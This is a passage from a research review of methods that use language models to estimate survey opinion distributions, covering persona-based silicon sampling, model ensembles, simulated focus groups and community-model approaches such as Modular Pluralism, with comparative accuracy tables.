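A model's answers can also be consistent without being accurate. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), models stated distributions for a survey of security experts. Each model gave similar figures from run to run, but they did not faithfully reproduce the experts' answers. Averaging repeated answers from the same model reduces random variation but does not remove an error that all the answers share.

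### What a user with text access can do

This approach does not require token probabilities. Bang and colleagues got all their GPT and Claude results from written percentages, with web search and other tools switched off, so OpenAI's and Google's restrictions hardly affect people who use this approach. For a user who can only send and receive text, it is the best-supported place to start on questions about public opinion in well-studied countries.

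How the request is worded and divided matters less than the data it includes. Bang and colleagues found that rewording the prompt made little difference. Asking one question per call, instead of twenty at once, raised the worth of Claude Fable 5.2 from 23 to 26.5 respondents but did nothing for the GPT models. Adding real results from the same survey helped much more, even when they came from small samples. When the prompt included results from only 100 respondents, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 50 respondents, compared with 54 when it included the full results.

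It is worth looking for a recent poll on the same question before asking a model. For 44 questions that the weekly poll repeated within about a month, the earlier result alone was as informative as a poll of 286 respondents, several times the figure for any model without data. Adding that result to the prompt raised Claude Fable 5.2's figure to 390 respondents, but the other models showed no clear gain.

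For a new question with no related data, a user of the strongest closed models can expect estimates that are, on average, about as accurate as interviewing a few dozen people, but sometimes far off with no warning. That is enough to pilot a questionnaire or to find questions likely to divide people. Bang and colleagues advise still using full human samples for any single question on which a lot depends, and for populations with little presence online.

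## The case for simulating many respondents or combining several models

A population's opinion distribution is a count of its members' answers. Some researchers conclude that a model should produce one in the same way, so they prompt it to answer in the role of many different people, in proportion to their shares of the population, and count the replies. The model then only has to predict how each kind of person would answer, rather than estimate the final tally directly. Simulation could also provide a full set of respondents whose answers a researcher can break down by any trait or compare across questions, which stated percentages don't allow.

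### Personas and population weights

The method estimates the share of a population that gives answer y as

P(y) = Σ P(y | b) · P(b)

where b is a profile, such as a Republican woman of 70 with a college degree. The model supplies the first factor, the probability that someone with that profile gives answer y. A census or a large survey supplies the second, the share of people who fit the profile. Suppose 70% of simulated residents under 35 want a broad expansion of car-free streets, and 40% of older ones do. If 30% of the city's real residents are under 35, the estimate is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40% = 49%. A researcher who simulated equal numbers of each and left out the weights would get 55%.

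US census tables cover age, sex and education but not party affiliation, which is often the most informative trait for a political question. Researchers therefore often copy whole profiles from real survey respondents, which also keeps the traits in realistic combinations.

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method under the name "silicon sampling". They wrote a first-person backstory for each respondent in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters, and recorded the probability that GPT-3 would complete a sentence about their presidential vote with each candidate's name. GPT-3's average probability of a Republican vote was 39.1% for 2012, compared with 40.4% among the real respondents. The figures were 43.2% and 47.7% for 2016, and 47.2% and 41.2% for 2020, an election held after GPT-3's training text ended. GPT-3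 also gave the higher probability to the candidate the respondent had chosen for 85 to 89% of individuals.

This was a favourable test. The backstories included party and ideology, which almost determine how most Americans vote. Among pure independents, GPT-3 was right only 53 to 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. GPT-3 was also a pretrained model, the kind that Grief-Albert and colleagues found better at answering as individuals, and companies don't release the pretrained versions of their strongest models. The results for GPT-3 are therefore weak evidence about what a user of a closed chat model can expect.

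### Personas built from interviews

A short list of traits leaves out most of what makes people differ. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, put much more into the prompt. An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate each person and compares the model's predictions with that person's answers to the General Social Survey.

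| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With only demographic traits, one of the strongest closed models was barely better than giving everybody the most common answer. The interviews helped a lot, and most of the gain remained when Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript (67.1%).

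The distributions improved too. The simulated answers had 70% of the human standard deviation when the prompts contained demographics and 87% when they contained interviews and survey answers. The average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.31 to 0.16 steps of the answer scale. The richer prompts did not help with economic games played for real money, where no prompted simulation did better than predicting the average choice.

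One drawback is that researchers have to interview the people first. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 each for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. A researcher with one question would do better to ask those people directly, so the method is worthwhile only if the simulations are used to answer many later questions. Park and colleagues also warn that a simulation can predict individuals well and still get the spread of responses across the population wrong.

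### Two vaccine questions and a simple regression

In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) measured both kinds of accuracy on the same people. They gave three models the sex, age, years of education, family income, religion and party identification of each of 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey. The models then predicted each person's answers to two questions. One asked how far the person agreed that vaccines are safe, on a five-point scale. The other asked how much confidence they had in the federal government to ensure that COVID-19 vaccines were safe, with three possible answers. Each model answered ten times for each person, and Huang and Lee kept its most frequent answer.

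For comparison, they fitted an ordered logit model, a standard regression for ranked answers, to the same six variables, each time using nine tenths of the respondents and testing it on the remaining tenth. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real answers, in steps of the scale, and the variance of the predictions as a proportion of the real variance.

| Source of predictions | Vaccine safety, distance | Vaccine safety, variance | Federal oversight, distance | Federal oversight, variance |
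|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 1.64 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

GPT-5.4-mini, the furthest from the real answers, predicted that all 340 people would agree vaccines are safe, when 30% of them had not agreed.

The regression had an advantage because it learned from other respondents' answers, and the language models were given none. A user with no survey data couldn't fit such a regression. But its results show that six basic traits contain enough information to produce a much better distribution than any of the three models did.

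The models' largest shared error on vaccine safety was in the neutral category. In the survey, 26% of people neither agreed nor disagreed, but GPT-5.4-mini gave that answer to nobody, Gemini to 1% and Claude to 5%. On federal oversight the models erred the other way, putting 56 to 86% of people in the middle category, which only 38% had chosen. Huang and Lee suggest that many people pick "neither agree nor disagree" because they have no opinion, whereas a model infers a position from the profile in its prompt. They offer this explanation after the fact, and their data can't show what anyone meant by a neutral answer. If they are right, personas will tend to understate how many people have no view.

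All three models were also less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats on vaccine safety. Claude's average error was 1.62 steps for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats, Gemini's was 1.23 and 0.58, and GPT-5.4-mini's was 0.86 and 0.61. The two parties' average answers were only 0.64 steps apart, closer than a stereotype would suggest. Claude predicted that 34% of the whole sample would disagree that vaccines are safe, but only 4% did. Its errors also rose more steeply than the other models' from the Democratic to the Republican end of the scale.

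### Better for individuals, worse for the distribution

Huang and Lee then varied the prompt, using six versions in all. They put party identification first, in the middle or last, and wrote the profile either as casual sentences ("You are a 45 years old male...") or as a formal survey record with labelled fields. The match to the real distribution clearly improved in 15 of 24 comparisons and clearly worsened in two. On vaccine safety, a formal prompt with party first brought every model closer to the real distribution, by 0.13 to 0.31 steps.

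Both results that got worse were for Claude on federal oversight. Formal prompts raised its agreement with individuals but moved its distribution slightly further from the real one, by about 0.04 steps. The way errors combine explains how both can happen at once.

A model can make fewer errors about individuals and still match the distribution of opinion less well, because the match depends on whether errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose 50 people out of 100 would answer yes and 50 would answer no. With one prompt, the model gets 30 of each group right. It mistakes 20 yeses for noes and 20 noes for yeses, so it predicts exactly 50 yeses while being right about only 60 people. With a second prompt, it gets 45 of the yeses and 25 of the noes right. It is now right about 70 people, but it predicts 70 yeses because it mistakes 25 noes for yeses and only 5 yeses for noes.

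The measure of agreement can also mislead. Huang and Lee used weighted kappa, κ = 1 − MSE/D, where MSE is the mean squared error and D is the error expected from predictions with the same average and spread but no relation to the real answers. Spreading the predictions out raises D, so kappa can rise while the errors grow. Formal prompts raised Claude's kappa on federal oversight by 0.046, averaged over the three positions for party, even though its MSE rose by 0.017.

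Even trivial details of the prompt had noticeable effects. When Huang and Lee replaced a dollar income with the questionnaire's income bracket in the casual prompt, GPT-5.4-mini's distribution on vaccine safety moved 0.12 steps further from the human one, and Claude's moved 0.13 steps closer. Nobody could have predicted which way each model would move without the human answers.

The study covers only two questions about vaccines in one country, and two of its three models are small, cheap versions. It also takes one answer per person and never asks a model to state the distribution. In studies that compared the two approaches, stated distributions were usually closer to human responses. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), for example, reports divergences from the General Social Survey of 0.011 to 0.023 for stated distributions and 0.056 to 0.090 for single simulated answers.

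### When each group is unanimous

Suppose 60% of a country's voters belong to party L and 40% to party R. If 80% of L's voters and 30% of R's support a policy, national support is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. A model that makes every simulated L voter support the policy and every simulated R voter oppose it also produces 60% national support, even though its figures for both parties are wrong.

| | Real support | Simulated support | Total variation distance |
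|---|---|---|---|
| Party L | 80% | 100% | 0.20 |
| Party R | 30% | 0% | 0.30 |
| Whole country | 60% | 60% | 0 |

As with the two reversed groups described earlier, the national figure hides the simulation's errors. Out of every 100 voters, 12 are L voters who oppose the policy and 12 are R voters who support it. The simulation leaves out both groups, but the total is still correct because they are the same size. The gap between the parties, however, doubles from 50 points to 100. The total is also correct only for this mix of voters. In a region where L has 90% of the vote, real support would be 75%, but the simulation would give 90%, and census weights would not correct the error.

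A model can arrive at this result by giving a sensible answer for every individual. Any one L voter probably supports the policy, so "support" is the best single guess for each. To reproduce the group, the model would have to give the less likely answer for one L voter in five, but post-training makes chat models vary their answers less. In Huang and Lee's ten runs, Claude and Gemini gave almost identical answers every time, partly because the temperature was set at 0.2. A higher temperature doesn't solve this. Grief-Albert and colleagues sampled post-trained models at 1.5, and the models' replies were still 8 to 14 times more alike in wording than those of the pretrained versions.

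As in this example, post-trained models in the same study roughly doubled the differences between groups such as Democrats, Republicans and Protestants, while pretrained models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) measured the loss of variation across a whole sample. Simulated people varied less than real ones on all 27 questions about immigration and ethical norms, retaining about 24% of the human variance. On eight questions, all the simulated people gave the same answer.

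The problem extends beyond political parties. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) compared answers simulated by two open-weight models with European Social Survey responses from 30 countries, and concluded that the simulated answers followed assumptions about each country instead of the attitudes of its people.

### Whether the respondents resemble anyone

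A user who only wants to estimate the share of people giving each answer can ask the model for it directly. The remaining reason to simulate individual people is to see how answers go together, for example whether those who distrust the police also distrust the courts. For that, each simulated person needs a plausible combination of answers.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested this with 100 questions from each of two US surveys. They treated each respondent's answers as a point in space and measured the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. They then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the 95th percentile of the distances between real people and their nearest real neighbours. A ratio of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as another human sample would.

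| Source of respondents | World Values Survey (US) | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models, range | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the human shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Human shares plus correlations between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The second row of the table describes simulated people made by shuffling real answers at random, so that a person's answer to one question has no bearing on their answer to the next. All six models, of which only GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were closed, did worse than this baseline. Larger models, more reasoning or a fuller record of each person's earlier answers brought some results close to the baseline or slightly past it, but no setting beat the statistical model in the last row. Both comparisons used the real respondents' answers, so they can't replace simulation for someone who lacks that data. Still,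 simulated respondents that cover the public less well than randomly shuffled real answers are a poor basis for studying how opinions combine.

### Choosing personas by their answers

*Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) describes a system that uses a closed model to generate up to 300 personas, steering the process towards personas that give varied answers. Each persona need not represent a real kind of person. A regression then selects a small set of personas and weights them so that their combined answers match the real results on most of a survey's questions. The system uses this weighted set to predict the results on the remaining questions.

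Across 14 Pew surveys, the mean squared error on the held-out questions was 0.014, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points in an option's share. Personas derived from the US census and put through the same regression had an error of 0.029, or about 17 points. A run cost about 80 cents. In another test, personas generated for the United States and reweighted to fit Hong Kong's survey results were more accurate on average than personas generated for Hong Kong, but the Hong Kong personas did better on questions where the two publics differed most.

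These results suggest that a varied set of answers matters more than demographic realism. But the method depends heavily on the fitted weights. On one survey, weighting the personas equally instead raised the mean squared error from 0.0087 to 0.0332. The weights come from human answers to the same survey, so much of the accuracy does too. This makes the method similar to correcting a model's output statistically.

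### Combining different models

If one model gives too narrow a set of answers, a user could ask several and average the results. This works to the extent that the models make different mistakes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) sets out the standard formula. If each of N models has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

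σ²/N + ((N − 1)/N) · ρσ²

As N grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches ρσ², so adding models cannot reduce the variance below ρσ². It also doesn't reduce any bias that all the models share.

The measured correlations are high, but they come from factual questions rather than opinion surveys. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. At that correlation, averaging three equally accurate models cuts the typical error by 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were independent. Averaging an unlimited number of such models would cut it by only 12%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Repeated runs of one model varied independently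 around that model's average, but the models' averages had correlations of about 0.65 on robust measures, and combining the models barely reduced the bias. Better models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong, even if they come from different companies.

Huang and Lee did not average their models, but their figures show that pooling can correct some errors and leave others. On vaccine safety, GPT-5.4-mini's average answer was 0.67 steps too favourable and Claude's was 0.56 steps too sceptical, while Gemini's was nearly right. Pooling the three would almost eliminate the error in the average. It would still put only 2% of people in the neutral category, compared with the real 26%, because all three models underestimated that category. On federal oversight, pooling would put about 16% of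 people in the "great deal of confidence" category, compared with the real 43%.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) provide the largest comparison of models with human preferences in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using 60 everyday requests such as help with writing or travel plans. For each request, people chose among replies that expressed different values, for example religious tradition or secular reasoning. The researchers then collected replies to the same requests from 21 models and used GPT-4o to classify the values in them.

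People in every country varied widely in their values, but in English all 21 models leaned towards secular and self-expressive ones. The models' range covered only 41% of the human preference scores, and higher temperatures did not reliably widen it. Pooling these models' default replies would therefore give much the same outlook repeatedly and miss most of the others.

However, the models could express the missing values when asked. With ordinary sampling, a set of four replies from one model contained at least one traditional reply 15% of the time on average. When the researchers asked a model to write four replies representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Replies that one model generated this way were more useful for training on human preferences than ordinary samples from 21 models. This fits the view that default behaviour is a larger obstacle than missing knowledge, although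 it concerns which values appear, not how common each one is. The models answered without personas, so the study doesn't test whether personas drawn from a census would have done better.

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* had six models imitate six individual security professionals, and the models rarely agreed with one another or with the people they were imitating. When the models instead estimated how a whole group of practitioners would answer, they produced similar distributions. In a comparison with yearly industry surveys from 2017 to 2025, the models' distributions were closer to each other than to the practitioners' in every year. Six professionals are too few for firm conclusions, and most of the models are now old, but the results suggest that an ensemble can fail in two ways. Models imitating individuals can give varied answers without coming any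 closer to real people, and models estimating group responses can agree because they share an error, so their agreement isn't a reliable sign of accuracy.

### Simulated deliberation

A system can let simulated people respond to one another instead of averaging their separate answers. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2024) is a software library for this. A user creates agents, which are language models with optional personas, and arranges them in a structure that determines which replies each agent receives. The agents can work separately, build on each other's answers in a chain, debate in pairs or pass their replies through a network. Another model, the moderator, can then summarise the discussion. The library draws personas from ANES respondents according to their survey weights, so over many draws the personas match the US adult population.

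Ashkinaze and colleagues link this use of representative personas to distributional pluralism. But Huang and Lee's results show that a representative set of profiles can still produce unrepresentative answers. An ordinary poll records what people think before anyone has tried to persuade them, so if agents read each other's replies and change their minds, the final count estimates something else. A moderator's summary may contain no count at all. Only agents that answer separately and without a moderator reproduce the original method of silicon sampling.

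Three experiments with Plurals used simulated focus groups to help write proposals for a particular audience. Real members of that audience then chose between these proposals and ones a model had written without a focus group. Conservatives preferred the focus group's ideas for a solar panel company in 88% of trials. Liberals preferred its charter school ideas in 69% and its homeless shelter proposals in 66%. Three smaller studies found that detailed ANES personas gave more varied replies than an ideological label alone, that agents followed instructions to argue rationally or emotionally, and that moderators could screen requests according to a user's values. These results are useful for drafting messages, but none of the six studies compared the agents' answers with a population's opinion distribution.

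## The case for adding outside models that represent communities

Persona prompts and ensembles of general models can only draw on what those models learned in training. If a model's training text included very little by members of a community, asking it to answer as one of them won't supply the missing opinions. To add those opinions, some researchers train a small model, called a community model, on the community's own writing and put its comments in the closed model's prompt.

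In *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) make the general case for combining models. They argue that a single model underrepresents diverse populations and that training it further doesn't easily fix this. Combining models is also practical for users of closed models, who can't retrain the large model but can train a small one themselves. If a community is missing, they can add a model for it without changing anything else.

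The case for stated percentages, by contrast, relies on information the closed model already has. Each argument could hold for different communities. A community model probably adds more for a group that writes little in public, or that writes in places missing from the developer's training data.

### What models can exchange

Feng, Ding and colleagues group methods for combining models by the level of access each method needs. At the API level, software only chooses which model gets each question. At the text level, one model's reply becomes part of another's prompt, as in the simulated discussions described earlier. At the logit level, software combines the scores that several models give to each possible next token. At the weight level, software merges the models' parameters.

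API-level and text-level methods work with any closed model. Logit-level methods generally need scores for the whole vocabulary, but closed interfaces return the top few at most. Weight-level methods can't be used because the weights aren't available. A method for closed models therefore has to pass its information through text.

### How Modular Pluralism works

In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) introduced the system that later studies have tested most. They started with Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with published weights. They trained three copies of it on news and three on social media, using left-leaning text for one copy in each group, centrist text for another and right-leaning text for the third.

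The large model then uses the six models' comments in one of three ways, depending on the aim. To show the range of views, it summarises all six comments in one reply. To adopt a perspective on request, it picks the comment that best fits and answers with that comment in its prompt. To match an opinion distribution, the system goes through three steps:

1. Each community model writes a comment on the survey question.
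2. The large model answers the question six times, with a different comment in the prompt each time. The token probabilities of the answer options give six distributions, d₁ to d₆.
3. The system averages them as d = Σ wᵢdᵢ. The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and represent each community's share of the population.

Here is how this could work for the question about car-free streets, with invented figures and equal weights.

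| Comment in the prompt | Expand broadly | Expand with exemptions | Keep as is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Left-leaning social media | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Centrist news | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Centrist social media | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Right-leaning news | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Right-leaning social media | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Average | 50% | 30% | 20% |

For a more conservative city, a user could give the two right-leaning models half the total weight, and the estimate for broad expansion would fall to 44%.

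Choosing how much weight to give each community is harder than it looks from the formula. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues give the example of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents, whose numbers are known. But there is no census of the people whom centrist social media posts represent, and the people who read right-leaning news overlap with those who post on right-leaning forums. In their experiments, they weighted the communities equally by default.

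### Doing without token probabilities

The second step needs token probabilities, which the strongest closed models no longer return. The user can instead estimate them by sampling a separate batch of answers for each comment. If comment i has weight wᵢ and nᵢ sampled answers, and pᵢ is the probability of an option given that comment, the standard error of the option's final share is √(Σ wᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ).

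With 17 answers for each of the six comments, or 102 in all, the error for "expand broadly" in the example above is 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5 points for an ordinary sample of 102 answers. Spreading the calls evenly over the comments is slightly more accurate because it prevents drawing too many answers from one side. The method therefore needs no more calls than plain repeated sampling, although each prompt is longer.

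Sampling, however, requires many more calls to the large model than reading token probabilities does. A benchmark with 100 questions and six groups would take 61,200 calls instead of 3,600. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues estimate that six community models add only about 10% to the computation required by a model with 405 billion parameters. That estimate counts only the small models and leaves out the extra computation needed for the large model to answer six times instead of once.

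In the original design, one comment represents a whole community. A user who is already sampling could generate a new comment for every call with little extra computation, so that the large model's input also reflected disagreement within each community. Another option is to ask the large model for percentages after each comment, which takes only six calls. The studies in this section test neither variant.

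### The original results

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues tested six large models that are now well out of date. The only closed one, which they called "ChatGPT", was two OpenAI models. They used davinci-002, which had only been pretrained, and gpt-3.5-turbo, which had also been post-trained, but they were not certain that the second came from the first. The table shows the average Jensen-Shannon distance from national survey results in GlobalOpinionQA, where lower is better.

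| Method | Pretrained | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.360 | 0.435 |
| Instruction to reflect diverse values | 0.335 | 0.390 |
| One community model, picked by the large model | 0.345 | 0.418 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.274 | 0.316 |

Modular Pluralism was the closest in both columns, but the size of the gain depends on the comparison. According to the paper's appendix, the prompts for Modular Pluralism and for the instruction to reflect diverse values included an added sentence naming the country. The prompt with only the question apparently did not, so some of the fall from 0.435 to 0.316 may come from the country's name. Compared with the instruction, Modular Pluralism reduced the distance by 19% for the post-trained model and 18% for the pretrained one.

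These results also supply some of the missing evidence on general instructions to "reflect diverse views". When the prompt named the country, the instruction brought ChatGPT somewhat closer to the surveys but moved the post-trained Llama 2 13B slightly further away (0.337 against 0.322).

Averaging six distributions flattens them, which helps any model that puts too much probability on one answer, so flattening alone could explain the improvement. The researchers checked this by measuring entropy on OpinionQA. For the post-trained ChatGPT, entropy rose from 0.40 to 0.71, so flattening probably accounts for some of its improvement. For the pretrained version, entropy barely changed (1.07 and 1.06), yet its match to the surveys also improved. This is fairly good evidence that the comments contributed information and not just spread, though it would be stronger if the baselines had included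 a uniform guess.

The improvement was largest for the United States, at 26%, and smallest for Nigeria, at 9%. The pretrained Llama 2 13B got worse on Nigeria, going from 0.274 with the question alone to 0.296. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues point out that their news and social media texts were mostly American or Western, which would explain the pattern.

They then tested the approach's central promise, that a user can fill a gap by adding a model. They trained a new community model for each continent on descriptions of cultural norms, and added either the Asian or the African one to the original six. The Asian model cut the distance by an average of 5.2% for Japan and India, and the African model cut it by 6.7% for Nigeria and Kenya. Results for other countries hardly changed. These gains are small, about 0.02 on a distance of about 0.3, but each came from a single model for a whole continent.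 Because all seven models were weighted equally, that model supplied only a seventh of the final answer.

The comments can help only if the large model uses them. When it summarised the six comments, its summaries reflected only 51% of them on average (58% of social media comments and 45% of news comments). About a third of the sentences in its summaries came from none of the comments. These figures cover only summaries, so it isn't clear how much a comment shifts the large model's answer to a survey question.

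*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites Modular Pluralism to show that systems can technically produce plural outputs. That seems a fair reading of the original experiments, but later tests by other researchers were less favourable, particularly on the range of views.

### A test on health questions

Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), in *VITAL*, built a benchmark of about 13,100 situations and 5,400 multiple-choice questions related to health, such as refusing a vaccine or helping a dying relative end their life. They ran Modular Pluralism, with its original community models, on eight large models and compared it with simpler methods.

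Replies covered a wider range of views with a plain instruction to reflect diverse values than with Modular Pluralism, for all eight post-trained models. ChatGPT's replies covered 32% of the relevant values with the instruction and 18% with Modular Pluralism. The scoring method exaggerates this gap because it checks each sentence for a value, which favours longer replies. Replies averaged 11.6 sentences with the instruction and 5.2 with Modular Pluralism. But human judges and GPT-4 also compared pairs of replies, and the instruction had the highest win rate against Modular Pluralism with both kinds of judge.

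The loss seems to have happened in two places. First, the comments omitted some values. For a person considering donating their only kidney, for example, none of the six comments mentioned personal autonomy or religious belief. The large model then left out much of what the comments contained. The comments covered 48% of the relevant values, but the final replies covered only 15 to 25%, depending on the model. Shetty and colleagues attribute this second loss mainly to the large model favouring comments in certain positions in the prompt. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the summarising step by training one small model to present several views, but this replaces the closed model instead of improving it.

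The post-trained models adopted a requested perspective more accurately with the instruction than with Modular Pluralism in 10 of 16 comparisons. The difference was large for ChatGPT, whose accuracy on situations involving a particular value was 70% with the instruction and 47% with Modular Pluralism.

Modular Pluralism did much better at matching distributions. On poll questions with results by country, it came closer than the instruction to the real answers for six of the eight post-trained models, even though the instruction here was to give confidence scores that reflect real-world distributions. With ChatGPT, the Jensen-Shannon distance was 0.274 for Modular Pluralism, 0.352 for the instruction and 0.374 for the question alone. One likely reason is that this version has no summarising step. The large model gives a separate answer for each comment, so it cannot drop one altogether.

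Flattening again explains part of the result. Modular Pluralism raised the entropy of answers from 0.32 to 1.06 for ChatGPT and from 0.21 to 1.04 for Qwen2.5-14B. Pretrained models, whose answers are already more spread out, matched the polls well without any community models. ChatGPT was the only case in which the post-trained model with Modular Pluralism came closer to the polls than the pretrained model given only the question.

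Shetty and colleagues also report distances for moral scenarios, but these are weak evidence about opinion because the correct distributions did not come from surveys. A scenario's correct distribution is 100% to 0% if the dataset treats the answer as clear and 50% to 50% if it treats the answer as ambiguous.

### A result worse than a uniform guess

The most damaging result for Modular Pluralism comes from *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025), which used it as a baseline for its own method of training models on survey results. Modular Pluralism matched human opinion less closely than a uniform guess did. On OpinionQA, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.285 for Modular Pluralism and 0.178 for a uniform guess. On questions from the General Social Survey, the distances were 0.279 and 0.208.

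Details in the paper's appendix make the result much less conclusive. Suh and colleagues used the pipeline designed for adopting a perspective, in which the large model (GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct) picks the one comment that best fits the group and answers with only that comment in its prompt. They did not average six distributions, so their result tests a different part of the system, and the weighted average might have done better.

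This pipeline is likely to produce a poor distribution because each community model chooses an answer and explains it. If the selected comment argues for answer B, the large model is likely to put nearly all its probability on B. That can improve its guess at a group's most common answer while leaving almost no probability for the others, which is what happened. On OpinionQA, the error rate for the most common answer fell from 72.7% with ordinary prompting to 55.6%. Suh and colleagues also attribute the poor distribution to the usual overconfidence of post-trained models.

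The score of 0.285 is also best compared with those of other post-trained models, because GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is post-trained. In the same study, models that had only been through pretraining matched human opinion much more closely, scoring between 0.138 and 0.209 on OpinionQA with ordinary prompts. But the post-trained version of Llama 2 7B scored 0.308 with an ordinary prompt, so Modular Pluralism may not have made GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's match any worse.

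Another possible reason is that the community models did not represent the groups in the test. Suh and colleagues compared the system with 22 groups, including Hindus, people living in the South and people earning less than $30,000. All six comments came from models trained on text sorted by political leaning. None is an obvious match for a Hindu respondent, so the large model had to pick among irrelevant options. The original experiments showed a milder version of this pattern, with Modular Pluralism improving accuracy on OpinionQA's most common answers by 12.8% for groups defined by political party, compared with 8.9% on average.

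These reasons can't explain everything. Even when scored on predicting the most common answer, as in the original study, Suh and colleagues' version was right only 44% of the time, while Feng, Sorensen and colleagues had reported 56% for ChatGPT. The two studies used different versions of the large model and different sets of questions, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the method. The fairest conclusion is probably that selecting one comment is a bad way to produce a distribution, and that the case for averaging still rests on the original experiments and the health polls.

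### What a weighted average can't fix

If the weights are right, the total variation distance between the average and the population's distribution is never larger than the weighted average of the distances between the components and their communities. For example, if each component is 0.20 from its community's real distribution, the average is at most 0.20 from the population's, and it is closer if some of the errors cancel out.

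A weighted average always lies between its smallest and largest components. If one component assigns 10% to an answer and another assigns 30%, no mix of the two can produce 50%. Reaching 50% would take weights of −1 and 2, which cannot be shares of a population.

Adding a community model widens the range of possible estimates but may not help much. Suppose six components give an answer 20% on average, and a new one gives it 90%. With equal weights, the estimate rises to 30%. To reach 50%, the new model would need 43% of the weight. If its community makes up only 5% of the population, weighting it correctly raises the estimate to just 23.5%. If the true figure is 50%, the six existing components must be badly wrong about their own communities, and adding a model won't correct that error unless the user gives it far more weight than its community's share of the population.

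This situation is quite likely with a closed chat model, because the same large model produces every component. If post-training has made it favour one answer, it will probably favour that answer whichever comment is in the prompt, and averaging won't remove the shared error. Overconfidence also makes the average less accurate. If the large model puts all its probability on one answer each time, the average of six components can only give shares of 0, 17, 33, 50, 67, 83 or 100%, so a view held by 5% of people would get either 0% or at least 17%.

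The approach therefore relies on each component matching its community, which Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, calls "a strong and difficult-to-test assumption". It is easier to test for some communities than others. A user can compare a component for Republicans with a poll of Republicans, but there is no poll of the people whom a collection of centrist news articles represents. What journalists write may also differ from what their readers think. Suh and colleagues raise a similar objection to social media text, because some groups post a lot and others hardly at all.

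### Replacing trained models with prompted roles

If the comments matter more than the models that write them, a user might not need to train any models. Shetty and colleagues tried a first version of this idea in the VITAL study by giving an ordinary Mistral-7B model six roles, such as patient or community health worker. Its comments covered 44% of the relevant values, compared with 48% for the six trained community models. With ten roles, coverage rose to 49%.

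Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025) turned this into a full system called EthosAgents in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*. For each question, one model (DeepSeek-R1) generates six personas, each with a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a role in the situation. A smaller model (Qwen2.5-7B) then writes a moral comment of about 180 words for each persona. The large model uses these comments as in Modular Pluralism. To match a distribution, it answers once per comment, and the system averages the results.

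The next table gives Jensen-Shannon distances for VITAL's poll questions. The first column is for pretrained models and the others are for post-trained ones. Zhong and colleagues took their baseline scores from the earlier study but left out the plain instruction, which this table includes.

| Model | Pretrained, question alone | Post-trained, question alone | Instruction | Modular Pluralism | EthosAgents |
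|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.307 | 0.349 | 0.347 | 0.395 | 0.261 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.291 | 0.312 | 0.342 | 0.305 | 0.259 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.235 | 0.329 | 0.236 | 0.281 | 0.254 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.243 | 0.408 | 0.439 | 0.333 | 0.307 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.242 | 0.441 | 0.429 | 0.329 | 0.253 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.214 | 0.366 | 0.403 | 0.312 | 0.278 |
| ChatGPT | 0.307 | 0.374 | 0.352 | 0.274 | 0.231 |

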